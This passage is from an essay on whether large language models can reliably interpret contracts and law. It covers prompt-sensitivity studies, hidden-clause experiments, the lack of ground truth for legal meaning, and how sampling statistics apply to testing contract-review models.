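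GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but Grimmelmann and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even to a perfectly stable model. They write that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning", so an experiment can only compare a model with other measures, such as dictionaries, surveys or judges' opinions. Their example is the lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who found that Claude decided 27 of 37 Supreme Court cases the way the Court did, but often thought Claude's analysis was more persuasive than the Court's. Anyone who prefers Claude's decisions in the other ten cases no longer treats the Court's decisions as the correct answers, and so can't use the 27 matches to show that Claude is accurate.

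Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a text means, because subtle, possibly unintentional changes to the prompt can reverse the answer. They would still let judges use models to look for overlooked arguments.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi also finds that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman estimate from his published numbers that rephrasing the question would reverse GPT-4.1's verdict at most 3% of the time in two of his five disputes, 2% to 9% in a third, and roughly 30% to 50% in the other two. All five came from hard appellate cases, so the last two may have no clear answer. Even so, a judge who asked only once could not know that another phrasing might reverse the verdict.

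### How far a hidden clause reaches

Arbel and Hoffman reply that their hidden clauses provide a ground truth. The clauses do provide one for predictions of what a missing clause says, which refutes the claim that no experiment could show such a prediction to be right.

Hiding a clause and asking a model to restore it doesn't help settle disputes about what a word in the contract means. In one case, a Swiss buyer and a New York seller disagreed about whether "chicken" meant only young birds for broiling or included older stewing fowl. If researchers hid the word, a good model would restore "chicken", but that wouldn't show which birds the word covered. Even in the hidden-clause experiments, writing the answer key took some interpretation, as the bottle dispute showed.

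Real gaps may also differ from artificial ones, as Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge. When a clause is removed to create a gap, traces of it may remain elsewhere in the contract, such as cross-references. Parties sometimes leave a point out because they could not agree on it, and then there is no shared intention to recover. Disputes with predictable outcomes tend to settle, which leaves courts with the harder ones.

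The two sides are closer in practice than their argument suggests. Arbel and Hoffman want model predictions to be used as evidence in court, with the model, version, prompt and settings disclosed so that the opposing party can run its own query. Grimmelmann and colleagues do not object when a litigant offers a model's output as evidence that the opposing party can challenge. They also accept that researchers can test models on routine tasks with verifiable results, such as finding the clause that specifies where a lawsuit must take place.

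Working out who pays under an indemnity takes more interpretation than finding a clause, but competent lawyers would still agree on the answer. When independent experts agree, researchers can use their answers to grade a model without needing a theory of legal meaning. However, a test that discards every question experts dispute can't show how a model handles contested clauses, which are the ones most likely to end up in court.

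### Two different questions

A company buying contract software mainly needs to know whether the model's answers track operative effect across the range of documents it will review. Whether the model understands those documents in the full sense is a separate question. A judge may also care about that question, because people expect a court's decision to come from a person who has weighed the reasons.

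If a lawyer shows that she understands gross negligence, we expect her to handle cases that nobody has tested her on. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why that inference may fail for a model, but they also point out that ordinary sampling still works. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions should score about 95% on further questions from the same source.

| Test | Does the model understand in the full sense? | Do its answers track operative effect? |
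|---|---|---|
| Finding or classifying clauses | Cannot say | Barely, since the type of clause is often enough |
| Questions about ordinary contracts | Cannot say | Partly, since the usual answer is often right |
| Predicting a hidden clause | Cannot say | Only indirectly, since the model never sees the words |
| Expert ratings | Cannot say | Only if the experts check the effect |
| Defining and using a concept | Failures are some evidence against it | Yes, for the concepts and uses tested |
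| Altered documents, scored in sets | Cannot say | Yes, for documents like those in the test |

The phrase "documents like those in the test" matters most when unusual clauses are rare. Suppose that 2% of a company's contracts contain a reversed carve-out like the one in the altered indemnity. A random sample of 300 contracts would include about six, so a model that always gave the usual answer would still score about 98%. The company should therefore test the unusual clauses separately. If a model made no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen contracts with reversed carve-outs, the company could be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such contracts was below about 3%. That figure would not apply to contracts with other unusual terms.
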